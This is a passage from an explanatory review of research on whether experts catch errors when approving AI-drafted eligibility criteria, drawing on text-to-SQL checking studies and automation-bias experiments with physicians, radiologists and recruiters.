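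Even when an expert spots a misinterpretation, the system has to interpret the correction correctly. Chen, Serapio and colleagues (2026) tested this in *CohortFlow* with 126 scripted corrections to patient queries, such as adding an exclusion or changing a threshold. They compared their system, which edits only the part of the query that the correction affects, with one that rewrites the whole query each time.

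After a correction, the requirements matched the reference version with an F1 of 77.0% in the edited query and 76.4% in the rewritten query. The scoring counted synonyms as errors, so many of the mismatches may have been harmless. Mistakes in the logic that combines requirements are more worrying. In the 35 cases the researchers could compare, the logic was right in 85.7% of the edited queries and 94.3% of the rewritten ones, although the difference was not statistically significant.

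One of their examples starts with a request for patients with type 2 diabetes or hypertension. The user then adds that patients must be under 40. The correct result is:

(diabetes OR hypertension) AND under 40

If a system attached the age limit only to hypertension, diabetic patients of any age would qualify. The expert would see all three conditions in the list and might well assume the correction had worked.

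Eight of the corrections were deliberately ambiguous, and the right response was to ask what the user meant. The editing system asked about one of them and the rewriting system about four. Both used a small model with 8 billion parameters, and a leading model would probably do better. The corrections were written for the test rather than collected from clinicians. Even so, an expert who changes a rule should read all of the revised version, including the parts that weren't supposed to change.

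### The missing experiment with planted errors

The most direct test would be to plant errors in draft criteria and count how many of them experts find. Three searches of arXiv, an online archive of research papers, found no such study, though a medical journal may have published one that these searches missed.

The closest experiment, reported in *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)* (2025), tested a language model as the checker. Researchers put deliberate errors into a table of information that people had extracted from ten sources, then asked the model to review it. The model caught one of ten wrong publication dates, none of seven wrong descriptions of a source's objective and one of four irrelevant passages. It also missed swapped rows and columns, which left 40 cells wrong, and cited page numbers to support the wrong entries. Checking a table against its sources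 is arguably easier than checking criteria against somebody's intention, so these results are a reason not to hand sign-off to another model, at least one of that generation.

*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) suggests which kinds of errors to plant when testing expert sign-off. Its benchmark contains 100 errors in psychology papers, ten per paper, for AI reviewers to find. The models found the first set too easily because the errors were so basic. To make good ones, the researchers had to delete text as well as insert mistakes, so that a careful reviewer would need to notice that something important was missing. A test of sign-off that planted only wrong words, like "alone" in the lithium draft, could therefore overstate how well experts catch errors.

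It would also need far more people than the Columbia study had. Suppose the ten coordinators had each checked two drafts, each containing one planted error, and had caught 12 of the 20 errors. That 60% rate matches the probability assumed in the lithium calculation, but its 95% confidence interval would run from about 36% to 81%, even if each person's two results were independent. The expected loss from the lithium rule alone could then be from about 4 to 13 of the 100 relevant studies. Measuring a 60% detection rate to within ten percentage points takes about 100 independent observations, and wrong words and missing conditions would each need a separate 100.

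## Experiments in which people check machine-written database queries

Researchers have studied people checking machine-written database queries, which are a similar kind of rule to eligibility criteria, but nobody seems to have planted errors in draft criteria. In these studies, a language model translates a plain-English question into SQL, and a person judges whether the query matches the question. An expert signing off on eligibility criteria makes much the same judgement, except that the criteria stay in prose. The experiments use everyday databases of books, countries and flights rather than medical records, and each question has an answer that researchers can grade.

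An SQL query specifies which tables to search, what conditions a record must meet and what to return. The computer follows these instructions exactly, so a query based on a misreading of the question returns the answer to a different question. Such misreadings are common. *PV-SQL* (2026) sorts the errors of six language models and attributes only 33.9% to the writing of the query. The other main source is misreading the question or the database.

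### Checking a model's query or writing one by hand

Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025), in *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, compared checking a model's queries with writing them by hand. They gave 12 questions about books, world geography and American legislators to 20 analysts and graduate students who knew SQL. Ten people typed the questions into a commercial tool, where GPT-4o wrote queries that they could read, edit and run. The other ten wrote their own SQL for the same databases in an ordinary editor.

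The people using the model spent 31% less time per question but got 46% of the answers right (55 of 120), compared with 64% (77 of 120) for those who wrote queries by hand. With ten people in each group, the difference in accuracy could be due to chance (p = 0.08; 95% confidence interval from 39 percentage points worse with the model to 2 points better). The tool kept timing out for one participant, who lost 11 answers as a result. Without that person, the model group's score rises to 50%. Both groups produced about the same number of correct answers per hour (4.6 with the model and 4.2 by hand).

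The conditions were favourable for checking. Every question came with a hint that named the relevant columns and operations, so it was much less ambiguous than a typical research question. The model's query was always visible, and in the recorded sessions people looked at the structure of the database on nearly every task. They don't seem to have rushed, because people using the model spent longer on the questions they got wrong (456 seconds on average) than on those they got right (374 seconds). But everyone received a flat $100, so accepting a doubtful answer didn't reduce their pay, whereas a researcher approving criteria for their own review has more at stake.

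The tool didn't save the model's first version of each query, so nobody knows how many errors the users caught. If GPT-4o alone would have got 30% right, the users improved its work considerably, but if it would have got 46% right, their checking achieved nothing overall. Ipeirotis and Zheng acknowledge that their data fit either possibility. To settle the question, they suggest giving people queries that run properly but answer the wrong question, and counting how many they catch.

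### Wrong answers that look right

In the model group, 34 of the 65 wrong answers came from queries that ran normally and returned a plausible result. Ipeirotis and Zheng call these silent failures. In the other group, silent failures accounted for 26 of the 43 wrong answers. Most of the remaining wrong answers in both groups were easy to notice because the user got an error message, an empty result or no answer.

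Someone who received only the normal-looking answers would get silent failures mixed in with correct answers. In the model group, 34 of these 89 answers (38%) were wrong, compared with 26 of 103 (25%) in the other group. This difference could also be due to chance, but in both groups at least a quarter of the normal-looking answers were wrong.

One task was to count the authors named Adam. Four of the ten people using the model submitted a query that searched for "Adam" anywhere in the name, so it also counted authors with the surname Adams, such as Douglas Adams, and returned 39 instead of 21. Both numbers are believable, so a user would have to look at the names or think about what the search pattern matches to find the mistake.

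Queries can also fail silently by excluding relevant records. Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples*, reviewed 240 queries that database experts had written for Spider, a widely used test set, and corrected 61 of them. For example, a query that counts republics by looking for the exact value "Republic" leaves out every country recorded as a "Federal Republic", and the result gives no sign that they are missing. Similarly, a model that reads a criterion requiring "bipolar disorder" too literally could exclude papers that say "manic-depressive illness".

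A wrong query can return the correct answer. *Explaining Queries over Web Tables to Non-Experts* (2018) gives the example of a question about the last year a football team played in a certain league. The correct query finds the team's latest year in that league, while a wrong one finds the earliest year in which the team got furthest in a cup competition. Both return 2004, so nobody could tell them apart by the answer alone. A small pilot can similarly mislead an expert when wrong eligibility criteria happen to give the right results.

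People may not look at the data unless something in the query seems wrong. Gu, Shang and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, watched 22 professional analysts check data analyses written by a model. The analysts often began by working out what the model had done, and checked whether the data made sense once they noticed a problem. This order is reasonable, but a rule that reads well gives a reviewer little reason to check the data, so an expert who reviews eligibility criteria this way may approve them without opening any excluded papers.

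People's satisfaction didn't reliably indicate accuracy either. Ipeirotis and Zheng had usable voice recordings from four people who used the model and seven who wrote queries by hand. When the model's users said something positive during a task, they got 57% of the answers right, compared with 38% when they didn't, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.43). For those writing by hand, the figures were 65% and 67%. Four recordings are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, and some of the remarks were about one step rather than the final answer. In both groups, people who sounded confused were less often right, so confusion was a better warning sign.

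### Three aids that didn't beat direct editing

If people miss errors because SQL is hard to read, a better display should help. In *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors* (2023), Ning, Tian and colleagues tested three such aids with 26 people, nine of them SQL novices. One, based on a system called DIY, broke the query into steps, explained each in plain English, and let users replace wrong parts from a drop-down menu. Another drew the query as a diagram. The third was a chatbot, based on a system called MISP, that asked questions and then revised the query. For comparison, participants also edited some queries directly, without an aid.

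All the queries were initially wrong. Participants repaired 55% by direct editing, 56% with the step-by-step explanations, 60% with the diagram and 53% with the chatbot. These differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.82), and the aids did not save time overall. On easy queries, direct editing was fastest.

Participants still liked the explanations. Half ranked them as the most useful aid, and most found them effective for identifying errors. Participants were less satisfied with them for repairs, because the menu could replace a part of the query but not add or remove one. The chatbot sometimes introduced new errors. When one participant asked it to change a column in one part of the query, it also changed a column elsewhere.

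The results by error type are harder to interpret because Ning and colleagues give two breakdowns that disagree. One covers the error types overall, and the other averages each type's results across the four ways of editing.

| Kind of error | Similar mistake in eligibility criteria | Repaired, overall breakdown | Repaired, average across the four ways of editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong value | Wrong threshold | 61% | 33% |
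| Wrong condition | "And" instead of "or" | 60% | 33% |
| Wrong column | Rule about the wrong characteristic | 54% | 57% |
| Wrong calculation | No close equivalent | 51% | 27% |
| Missing or unnecessary clause | Missing or unnecessary rule | 50% | 50% |
| Wrong table | Looking in the wrong part of the record | 47% | 36% |

Ning and colleagues conclude from the overall breakdown that people do best on local errors, such as a wrong value, which they can fix without changing the rest of the query, and that errors involving several tables are harder. This is plausible, but in the other breakdown, wrong values and conditions are among the hardest errors to repair. The random samples the researchers drew for their statistical tests may explain some of the discrepancy.

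The figure for missing and unnecessary clauses is 50% in both breakdowns. These errors are the closest match to a missing condition or the word "alone" in the lithium draft. Ning and colleagues group missing clauses with unnecessary ones, so the figure can't show whether people find omissions harder to notice.

The study measured error repair more than error detection. The tutorial showed participants how to fix errors, so they had good reason to expect some. The researchers also excluded queries that a participant skipped without changing anything, which made up less than 10% of the data. Some of those participants may have given up, but others may have thought the query was right, which at sign-off would mean approving a wrong rule.

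Small errors were also common. Ning and colleagues analysed 304 wrong queries from a system built on GPT-4, and 58 (19%) needed only one edit, such as replacing a word. An expert who skims a draft for obvious errors could miss a one-word mistake like "alone".

### What SQLucid did differently

Tian, Li and colleagues (2024) got much better results with *SQLucid*, an interface that let people edit the explanation. SQLucid turns each query into numbered steps in plain English. For example, a user might ask for the busiest airport in the first quarter of 2022 and see the step "Keep the records where month is January". The user can change this to January through March, and add a step for the year if the query left it out. The system then rewrites the part of the SQL that the edit affects.

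The user can also see what each step does to the data. Pointing at a column name in the explanation highlights that column in the database, and clicking a step shows the records that remain after it. DIY shows these intermediate results for a small sample, whereas SQLucid shows them for the whole database.

Thirty students, half of whom had never used SQL, tried SQLucid and versions of DIY and MISP on eight questions each. They got 85% of their completed questions right with SQLucid, 67% with DIY and 56% with MISP. They also completed more questions with SQLucid (6.6 of 8, against 5.4 with DIY and 3.0 with MISP). Fluent SQL users did only slightly better with SQLucid than beginners.

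The first query was right only about half the time with each tool, so the results also show roughly what share of wrong queries people repaired. With SQLucid, accuracy rose from 48% to 85%, so people repaired about 37 of every 52 wrong queries, or 71%.

| Tool | First query right | Completed answers right | Estimated share of wrong queries repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| MISP | 51% | 56% | 10% |
| DIY | 48% | 67% | 37% |
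| SQLucid | 48% | 85% | 71% |

The estimates in the last column assume that nobody changed a correct query into a wrong one. They are probably too high, because people skipped some questions and ran out of time for others, and those were likely harder. Still, 71% isn't far from the 0.6 probability of catching the word "alone" in the lithium calculation, and it comes from people who had a tool designed for checking.

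In the study by Ning and colleagues, people repaired 56% of the wrong queries with DIY and 53% with MISP, much more than the table suggests. Participants could edit the SQL directly, most knew some SQL, and the researchers had left out the hardest questions. Participants also saw only wrong queries, and people may look harder when they expect an error. In the SQLucid study, about half the queries needed no correction, which is closer to sign-off, where an expert doesn't know whether the draft contains a mistake.

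Tian and colleagues then tested SQLucid with some features removed. Eight participants got 81.6% of their completed questions right with the editable explanation alone, compared with 84.3% when they also had highlighting and intermediate results. They completed only about 40 to 50 questions with each version, so the difference is roughly one question. The editable plain-English steps probably account for most of SQLucid's advantage, although the extra features made people faster and more confident.

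However, confidence can exceed accuracy. When using SQLucid, participants rated their confidence in the final query at 6.4 out of 7, but 15% of their completed answers were wrong. When using DIY, they rated it at 5.3, and a third of their answers were wrong.

SQLucid's developers ran the test and compared SQLucid with two tools that Ning and colleagues had found no better than direct editing, but they didn't include direct editing in the comparison. The study therefore doesn't show that an experienced analyst would do better with SQLucid than by editing the query directly. The omission matters little for people who know no SQL, because they can't edit the query anyway.

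*SQLens* (2025) automatically flags likely errors by combining warnings from the database with a language model's reading of the question and query. These flags could draw people's attention to suspicious queries, but testing the detector doesn't show whether a person who sees a flag will correct the query.

### A readable query can still be wrong

The closest thing to a test with planted errors is a small experiment in *Semantic Decomposition of Question and SQL for Text-to-SQL Parsing* (Eyal, Bachar and colleagues, 2023). Four software engineers, each with more than five years' experience, judged whether about 20 complicated queries, half of them wrong, matched the questions they were meant to answer. The errors were a model's real mistakes, not planted ones, but the researchers knew which queries were wrong. Each engineer saw some queries in SQL and others in a more readable language that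 lists the steps in order.

The engineers judged 67% of the queries correctly in the readable language and 34% in SQL. Nearly all of the improvement came from correct queries, which they recognised 79% of the time in the readable language and 25% of the time in SQL. They recognised wrong queries only 53% of the time in the readable language and 50% in SQL, about the same as guessing.

Each language had only about 20 judgements of wrong queries, so the true rate for the readable version could be from roughly 30% to 75%. Even so, the 67% average is misleading as a measure of whether checking catches errors. Draft criteria are easier to read than either language, and if the same pattern holds, this may help experts approve good rules without helping them reject bad ones.

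### Asking people about examples instead of rules

Zhong and colleagues tested a way for people to check queries without reading them. A language model wrote up to 16 different queries for each question, and a program built tiny made-up databases on which those queries gave different answers. Eleven students with no SQL experience saw a question and one of these databases, and picked the answer they thought was right from several options. Their choice indicated which query was likely to be right.

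In one example, the task is to find the first names of students who have both a cat and a dog. One query finds the first names of cat owners and the first names of dog owners, then keeps the names on both lists. This gives the wrong answer if Alice Jones has only a dog and Alice Smith has only a cat, because "Alice" is on both lists. Zhong and colleagues say that even experts would find this mistake hard to spot in the SQL. Anyone shown these two students can see that the answer shouldn't include "Alice".

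To allow for human error, the method gives each query a starting probability, based on how often the model wrote it, and raises that probability when a student's answer agrees with the query. Students chose the right answer 72% of the time. By combining their answers, the method found the right query for 75% of the questions, while the model's most frequent query was right for 59%. The original database experts had also scored 75% on the corrected answer key. Two of the researchers built that key with the same tool, which may have favoured their method somewhat.

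The same approach could test the word "alone". Suppose a model writes several drafts for the lithium question, and 70% of them require lithium alone while 30% also allow combination treatment. The tool describes an otherwise eligible study in which patients took lithium with carbamazepine, and the expert says to include it. If the expert answers such questions correctly 90% of the time, the probability that the broader rule is right rises from 30% to 79%:

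(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 0.79

The expert would not have to notice the word "alone". Choosing pilot papers on which models disagree works on the same principle, but a made-up study can test a combination that doesn't appear in the pilot. The expert also needs to read only a few sentences to judge a made-up study. The databases in Zhong and colleagues' study had an average of eight records.

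This method works only if at least one draft contains the right rule. In the study, the model's drafts included the right query for 88% of the questions, so the method could not have scored higher. If every draft for the lithium question leaves out the requirement that patients were depressed, no example will separate the drafts on that point. An expert who happened to see a study of lithium for mania might still object if the tool offered an answer such as "none of these".

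### How far the comparison with prose criteria holds

Eligibility criteria are much easier to read than SQL. Many of the errors people struggled with involved joining tables, and inclusion rules have no close equivalent. Experts also know their subject and often wrote the research question themselves, whereas people in these experiments checked queries for somebody else's question. An expert reading draft criteria may therefore catch more errors than the SQL studies suggest, at least when the mistake is visible in the wording.

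But a reviewer can understand a criterion without knowing what it will select. A database always interprets an SQL query the same way, and SQLucid translates each query into English by fixed rules, so its explanation accurately describes what the query does. A screening model interprets a prose criterion each time it reads a paper. Even if a screening tool explained that interpretation in similar numbered steps, the model might not follow them. Gemini, for example, has given correct explanations and then made wrong screening decisions.

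People can also read an accurate explanation of a query without noticing that the query doesn't match the data. One of SQLucid's developers tried it on 100 questions and still got 11 wrong or gave up on them. In one case the question was about French citizens and the query looked for "French" in the citizenship column, but the database recorded citizenship as "France". This would have misled anyone who didn't know how the records were written. An expert who knows how older papers describe bipolar patients is more likely to catch a similar mismatch in eligibility criteria than one who knows only the current terms.

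Errors in eligibility criteria are also harder to count because the criteria lack a fixed meaning. Even SQL answer keys contain mistakes. Ipeirotis and Zheng found that they had been grading a question about the country with the lowest purchasing power against a query for the lowest inflation, and correcting this changed ten grades. Experts can reasonably disagree about eligibility criteria, so an experiment with planted errors would need rules that are clearly wrong for the stated question, and it would probably miss the borderline cases.

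Silent failure is likely to be at least as serious in screening as in database queries. A user who gets 39 authors named Adam can look through the names and find Douglas Adams, but a list of eligible papers looks normal even if it is missing 3 of the 15 lithium studies.

At sign-off, a screening tool could adapt SQLucid's intermediate results by applying the draft rules one at a time and showing how many papers each removes, with a few examples. Nobody seems to have tested this on eligibility criteria. An expert who overlooked the word "alone" in the draft might notice that the rule containing it removes many papers, and recognise one of the excluded trials. The counts would not reveal a missing rule, because a rule that isn't in the draft removes nothing. To find one, the expert would have to look at the remaining papers and notice any that should have been excluded, such as a study of lithium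 for mania.

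## Experiments on automation bias and expert judgement

In the database experiments, people checked queries about airports and authors, mostly without special knowledge of either. A doctor reading a diagnosis from ChatGPT can compare it with years of training, so the doctor's position is closer to that of an expert approving criteria in their own field. Since 2025, several research groups have given doctors wrong advice from language models and measured how often the doctors followed it.

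### Physicians with flawed recommendations from ChatGPT

The most direct test is a randomised trial from the summer of 2025, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. In the trial, 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could choose whether to consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

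Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed ones. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free recommendations and 76.1% of cases with flawed ones.

Only half of the second group's cases included wrong advice. If those physicians did as well as the first group on the remaining cases, they still correctly diagnosed about 62% of the cases with wrong advice (2 × 76.1 − 90.5). NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the advice was probably larger.

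The trial had no group that worked without ChatGPT, which makes the 14 points hard to interpret. A physician who spotted every error and ignored the advice might still score lower than a colleague who received correct advice. A simulated study of 223 health professionals, cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, measured a baseline and found that wrong advice reduced accuracy significantly below it, so wrong advice can be worse than no advice.

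### Radiologists and GPT-4's own mistakes

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) used mistakes that GPT-4 had made by itself. Its participants were 101 American radiologists with an average of 13.6 years' medical experience. Each diagnosed 20 real cases, with scans, from a quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. One group worked without AI, and the other three saw GPT-4's diagnosis in different forms.

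| What the radiologists saw | Cases GPT-4 got right | Wrong diagnoses the radiologists also gave |
|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | 25.0% or 30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood | 65% (first on the list) | 63.3% or 80.0% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 30.4% |

(Where there are two figures, the first is for cases in which GPT-4's explanation was correct although its diagnosis was wrong. The second is for cases in which both were wrong.)

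Some of these radiologists would have made the same mistake without GPT-4, but the measure still includes them among those who followed it. The share who gave up a correct opinion because of GPT-4 must therefore be smaller than the share in the table.

The results for the list of five may reflect the fact that doctors use such lists themselves, so one from GPT-4 may look as though somebody has already considered the alternatives. A tidy set of draft criteria could give the same impression. But GPT-4 got different cases wrong in each format, and its mistakes in the list may just have been more plausible.

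### One wrong classification, 60 patients

In both of these studies, each piece of advice concerned one patient. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested something closer to an eligibility rule, a classification applied to a whole series of patients. It asked physicians to treat 60 fictitious patients who had an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The labels were meaningless because the drug had the same effect in both groups. After each decision, the physician learned whether the patient had recovered.

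In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, so the correct effectiveness rating was 50 out of 100. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with or without it, so the correct rating was 0.

| | Drug that worked | Drug that did nothing |
|---|---|---|
| "Highly sensitive" patients who got the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients who got the drug | 56% | 37% |
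| Effectiveness rating for "highly sensitive" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Effectiveness rating for "low sensitivity" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both | 50 | 0 |

The physicians never discovered that the labels were wrong, and in the second experiment they also believed in a useless drug. Their own choices partly explain these errors. In the first experiment, they treated so many of the "highly sensitive" patients that on average they left only about three of the 30 untreated, too few to judge the drug well. A reviewer collects similarly one-sided evidence by reading only the papers that screening keeps.

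The task was artificial. The physicians knew only a patient's label and outcome, and nobody told them whether the AI had been validated. Vinas and colleagues advise caution in applying the result to real decisions. An expert on lithium would bring much outside knowledge to a draft, some of which might contradict a wrong rule. The finding still gives reason to doubt that reviewers will notice a mistaken criterion as the results come in.

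### Mammograms, electrocardiograms and prescribing alerts

Doctors followed wrong machine advice long before ChatGPT. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested category on the standard scale for breast imaging, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

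When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers. The two groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestion was correct. A team that sees its experts review only sound drafts therefore won't learn which of them would catch a bad one.

*Black Box Warning* (Schwartz, Link and colleagues, 2023) cites two other examples. Clinicians accepted a wrong automated diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs. In a study of electronic prescribing, incorrect alerts increased prescribing errors overall.

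*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't, though the groups into which it sorts the nine add up to ten. In five of the nine, paid online workers judged matters they had no stake in, such as whether an offender would commit another crime. All four studies that found no bias tested experts on tasks suited to their expertise. The other three studies that did so found much weaker evidence of bias.

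This is encouraging for sign-off, where experts approve criteria for their own research. But the radiologists in the mammogram experiment were also experts doing familiar work, and even the most experienced misjudged more than half of the wrongly labelled images.

### Screening job applicants

Of these experiments, the one closest to screening comes from recruitment. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) asked 93 people, mostly psychology students, to choose the best five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. Participants had up to ten minutes per job and a dashboard that rated every applicant.

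For each job, the researchers built in three errors, which participants could find only by clicking through from the opening screen to an applicant's details. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated a third because it didn't recognise the academic title "Magister". A model that interprets an eligibility criterion too narrowly would exclude a paper in much the same way.

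People who opened more of the most detailed pages chose more of the right applicants. The correlation was 0.49 for the first job and 0.34 for the second. Careful people may both check more and choose better, so the correlation doesn't prove that checking improved their choices. Checking could plausibly have helped, though, because the errors were visible only on those pages.

Participants in every group chose more than four of the five right applicants on average, so the task left little room for improvement. The score also combines the two kinds of error, so it can't show whether people found it harder to choose the underrated applicant than to reject the overrated ones. That comparison would be more useful for understanding false exclusions.

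### Why an expert might miss the word "alone"

An expert who approves "lithium alone" may not have read the rule properly. They may have read it, felt it was wrong, and decided the model probably had a good reason. Or they may have read it carefully without knowing that several important studies combined lithium with other drugs.

Failing to check the machine's output and deferring to it are both automation bias, because in each case the machine's involvement makes the expert's judgement worse. Similarly, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that people follow bad automated advice because they overlook signs of an error or believe the system's judgement is better than their own. Lacking the relevant knowledge is not automation bias, because the expert would have made the same mistake with a rule from a colleague, or might have written the faulty rule themselves.

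Each problem needs a different remedy. If experts don't check the rules, the tool has to make checking easier or harder to avoid, for example by asking for a separate decision on each rule. If they check the rules but defer to the model, they need a reason to trust their own judgement, such as a record of what they wanted before they saw the draft or evidence that the model often gets this kind of rule wrong. Neither remedy helps an expert who doesn't know about the combination studies. That expert needs to see some of the papers the rule excludes, or to ask somebody who knows the literature better.

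Few experiments can separate these causes. Kupfer and colleagues logged which pages people opened, so they could detect when someone hadn't looked. Spitzer and colleagues had a group without AI, whose errors give some idea of what radiologists didn't know. A study would need both page logs and a group without AI to measure how much each cause contributes.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) has a design that could help show why experts miss errors in draft criteria. The researchers planted errors in AI-written plans for a writing task. They asked participants how ready the plan was, put them through an exercise meant to make them think harder, and asked again. If experts reviewed draft criteria this way, one who caught an error only on the second attempt probably did not look closely or deferred to the AI at first. One who missed it twice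 may have lacked the knowledge to see it.

### Following a wrong rule and overlooking a missing one

Researchers traditionally divide automation bias into errors of commission and errors of omission. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), a study of AI-assisted scientific writing, defines commission as accepting incorrect information from the AI and omission as failing to notice a problem that the AI missed. By these definitions, a reviewer who approved "lithium alone" would make an error of commission, and one who approved a draft that never requires the patients to be depressed would make an error of omission.

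The physician and mammogram experiments mostly measure errors of commission, because participants saw a wrong diagnosis or category. There is less evidence on errors of omission. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes from recorded consultations, reports that omissions may be particularly hard to spot because the reader has to notice what is missing. AI reviewers seem to have the same difficulty. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, seven of the 100 planted errors were missed by every AI reviewer, and all seven were deletions.

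A pilot whose automated system fails to flag a fault can often find it on another instrument, but an expert reviewing draft criteria has no second source to check. If the expert doesn't notice that the draft omits the condition about depression, the cause could be automation bias, with the draft's neat appearance stopping the expert from thinking about what else was needed. The expert may also have just forgotten the condition, and would then have left it out of a handwritten list too.

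### Reading the draft before thinking

The draft may also change what experts believe they wanted. Psychologists call this anchoring, the pull that a number or suggestion exerts on later judgements. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) reports an experiment with 312 online participants who estimated a value after seeing an anchor either before or after the relevant information. The researchers measured how far each estimate had moved away from the anchor:

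index = |estimate − anchor| / |true value − anchor|

An index of 0 means the person repeated the anchor, and 1 means the estimate was as far from the anchor as the true value. The average was 0.51 when people saw the anchor before the information and 0.68 when they saw it afterwards. With an anchor of 100 and a true value of 200, these averages correspond to estimates of about 151 and 168. Seeing the information first reduced the anchor's influence but didn't eliminate it.

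A serum level of 0.8 mmol/L in the lithium draft could act as such an anchor. An expert who had no minimum level in mind might wonder whether 0.8 is too high and settle on 0.6, without asking why there should be a minimum at all. In the experiment, the researchers could measure the distance from a true value. An expert's intention, however, may be only partly formed before reading the draft, as it was for the people who changed their criteria while grading tweets, so a plausible draft can supply the rest without contradicting anything the expert had in mind.

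Writing down the essential criteria before opening the draft would keep a second expert independent, and it could help the first expert too. An expert whose note reads "any treatment with lithium" can see that the word "alone" in the draft conflicts with it, without relying on memory. The expert can also use the note to notice a missing rule, if they thought of that rule when writing the note.

In *Nothing works without the doctor*, an interview study about a risk-prediction system, a large proportion of physicians wanted to finish their own assessment first and then use the system's recommendation to question it. Kupfer and colleagues cite a recruitment study in which people who saw an automated ranking before reading about the applicants felt less capable and less satisfied with their decisions than people who saw it afterwards.

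Neither finding shows that writing first helps people catch more errors, and no one in the anchoring experiment was asked to commit to an answer before seeing the anchor. The case for it rests mostly on reasoning. But it takes perhaps ten minutes per review, which is very little compared with the reading time a wrong rule can waste.

### Warnings and traffic lights

In the recruitment experiment, a general warning made people check more but didn't clearly improve their choices. Kupfer and colleagues told one group that similar systems had made errors and that checking was essential. For the first job, this group opened an average of 15.2 detailed pages, compared with 8.3 in the group without a warning, and chose an average of 4.39 correct applicants, compared with 4.10. For the second job, the warned group chose an average of 4.39 correct applicants and the unwarned group 4.46. Neither difference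 in correct choices was statistically significant.

The warning did raise people's ratings of their own decisions, from 3.72 to 4.26 out of 5. Almost everyone did well on the task, so the experiment could have missed a benefit to accuracy. But a warning that makes experts more confident without making them more accurate could do harm at sign-off, because confident experts have less reason to run a pilot.

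A more specific warning did better in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial of 72 physicians with AI training. All saw ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations for six cases, with deliberate errors in three. Half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and an accuracy rating and a red, amber or green light for each case. The ratings averaged the judgements of three language models from different families. Physicians with these aids scored 7.6 points higher than those without (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

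The trial tested both aids together, so it can't show which one helped. The traffic light seems more likely to have helped because it showed physicians where to look. A similar light next to each draft criterion would be easy to build. But if all three models made the same mistake and rated "lithium alone" as sensible, the expert would see a green light beside the rule that most needed checking.

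Displaying a tool's benchmark score, such as 97% recall, on the sign-off screen might also discourage checking. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested how a stated defect rate affected an AI reviewer that checked drafts written by another AI. The true share of defective drafts was 30%, but when the researchers told the reviewer it was 3%, it made an average of 7.2 fewer checks. People may react differently.

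### Explanations and accountability

Most tools offer explanations as their main safeguard, and Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explanations help doctors find errors. Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

The figures on wrong diagnoses don't support that conclusion very well. Radiologists repeated 30.4% of GPT-4's wrong diagnoses when they saw its reasoning, and 25.0% and 30.6% in the two formats without it. The reasoning may have helped mainly by persuading them to accept correct diagnoses. GPT-4 was also right on one more case out of 20 when it reasoned step by step. The advantage of the reasoning remained after adjusting statistically for this difference, but it was not significant on the cases where GPT-4 was right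 in all three formats or wrong in all three.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* likewise reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong advice. For example, it would be easy to write a true explanation for the word "alone", since other drugs do make it harder to isolate lithium's effect, but the rule would still be wrong for this review.

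Requiring a signature on the criteria is one way to make reviewers responsible for them. Kupfer and colleagues tested whether responsibility makes people more careful by telling a third group that European data protection law obliged them to verify the dashboard's ratings and that they would have to justify their choices. These participants felt more responsible than the others, but they didn't check significantly more or choose better.

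An earlier flight simulation found that accountability for overall performance or accuracy did reduce automation bias. Kupfer and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. People in any experiment may already expect someone to evaluate them. Other research has found that people perform better when they are held accountable for how they reach a decision, but not when they are held accountable for its outcome. At sign-off, this would favour asking experts to record how they checked each rule rather than sign a statement accepting responsibility for the criteria.

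### Training and deliberate errors

The 20 hours of training did not fully protect the 44 physicians in Pakistan from being misled by wrong advice. The training may still have helped, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

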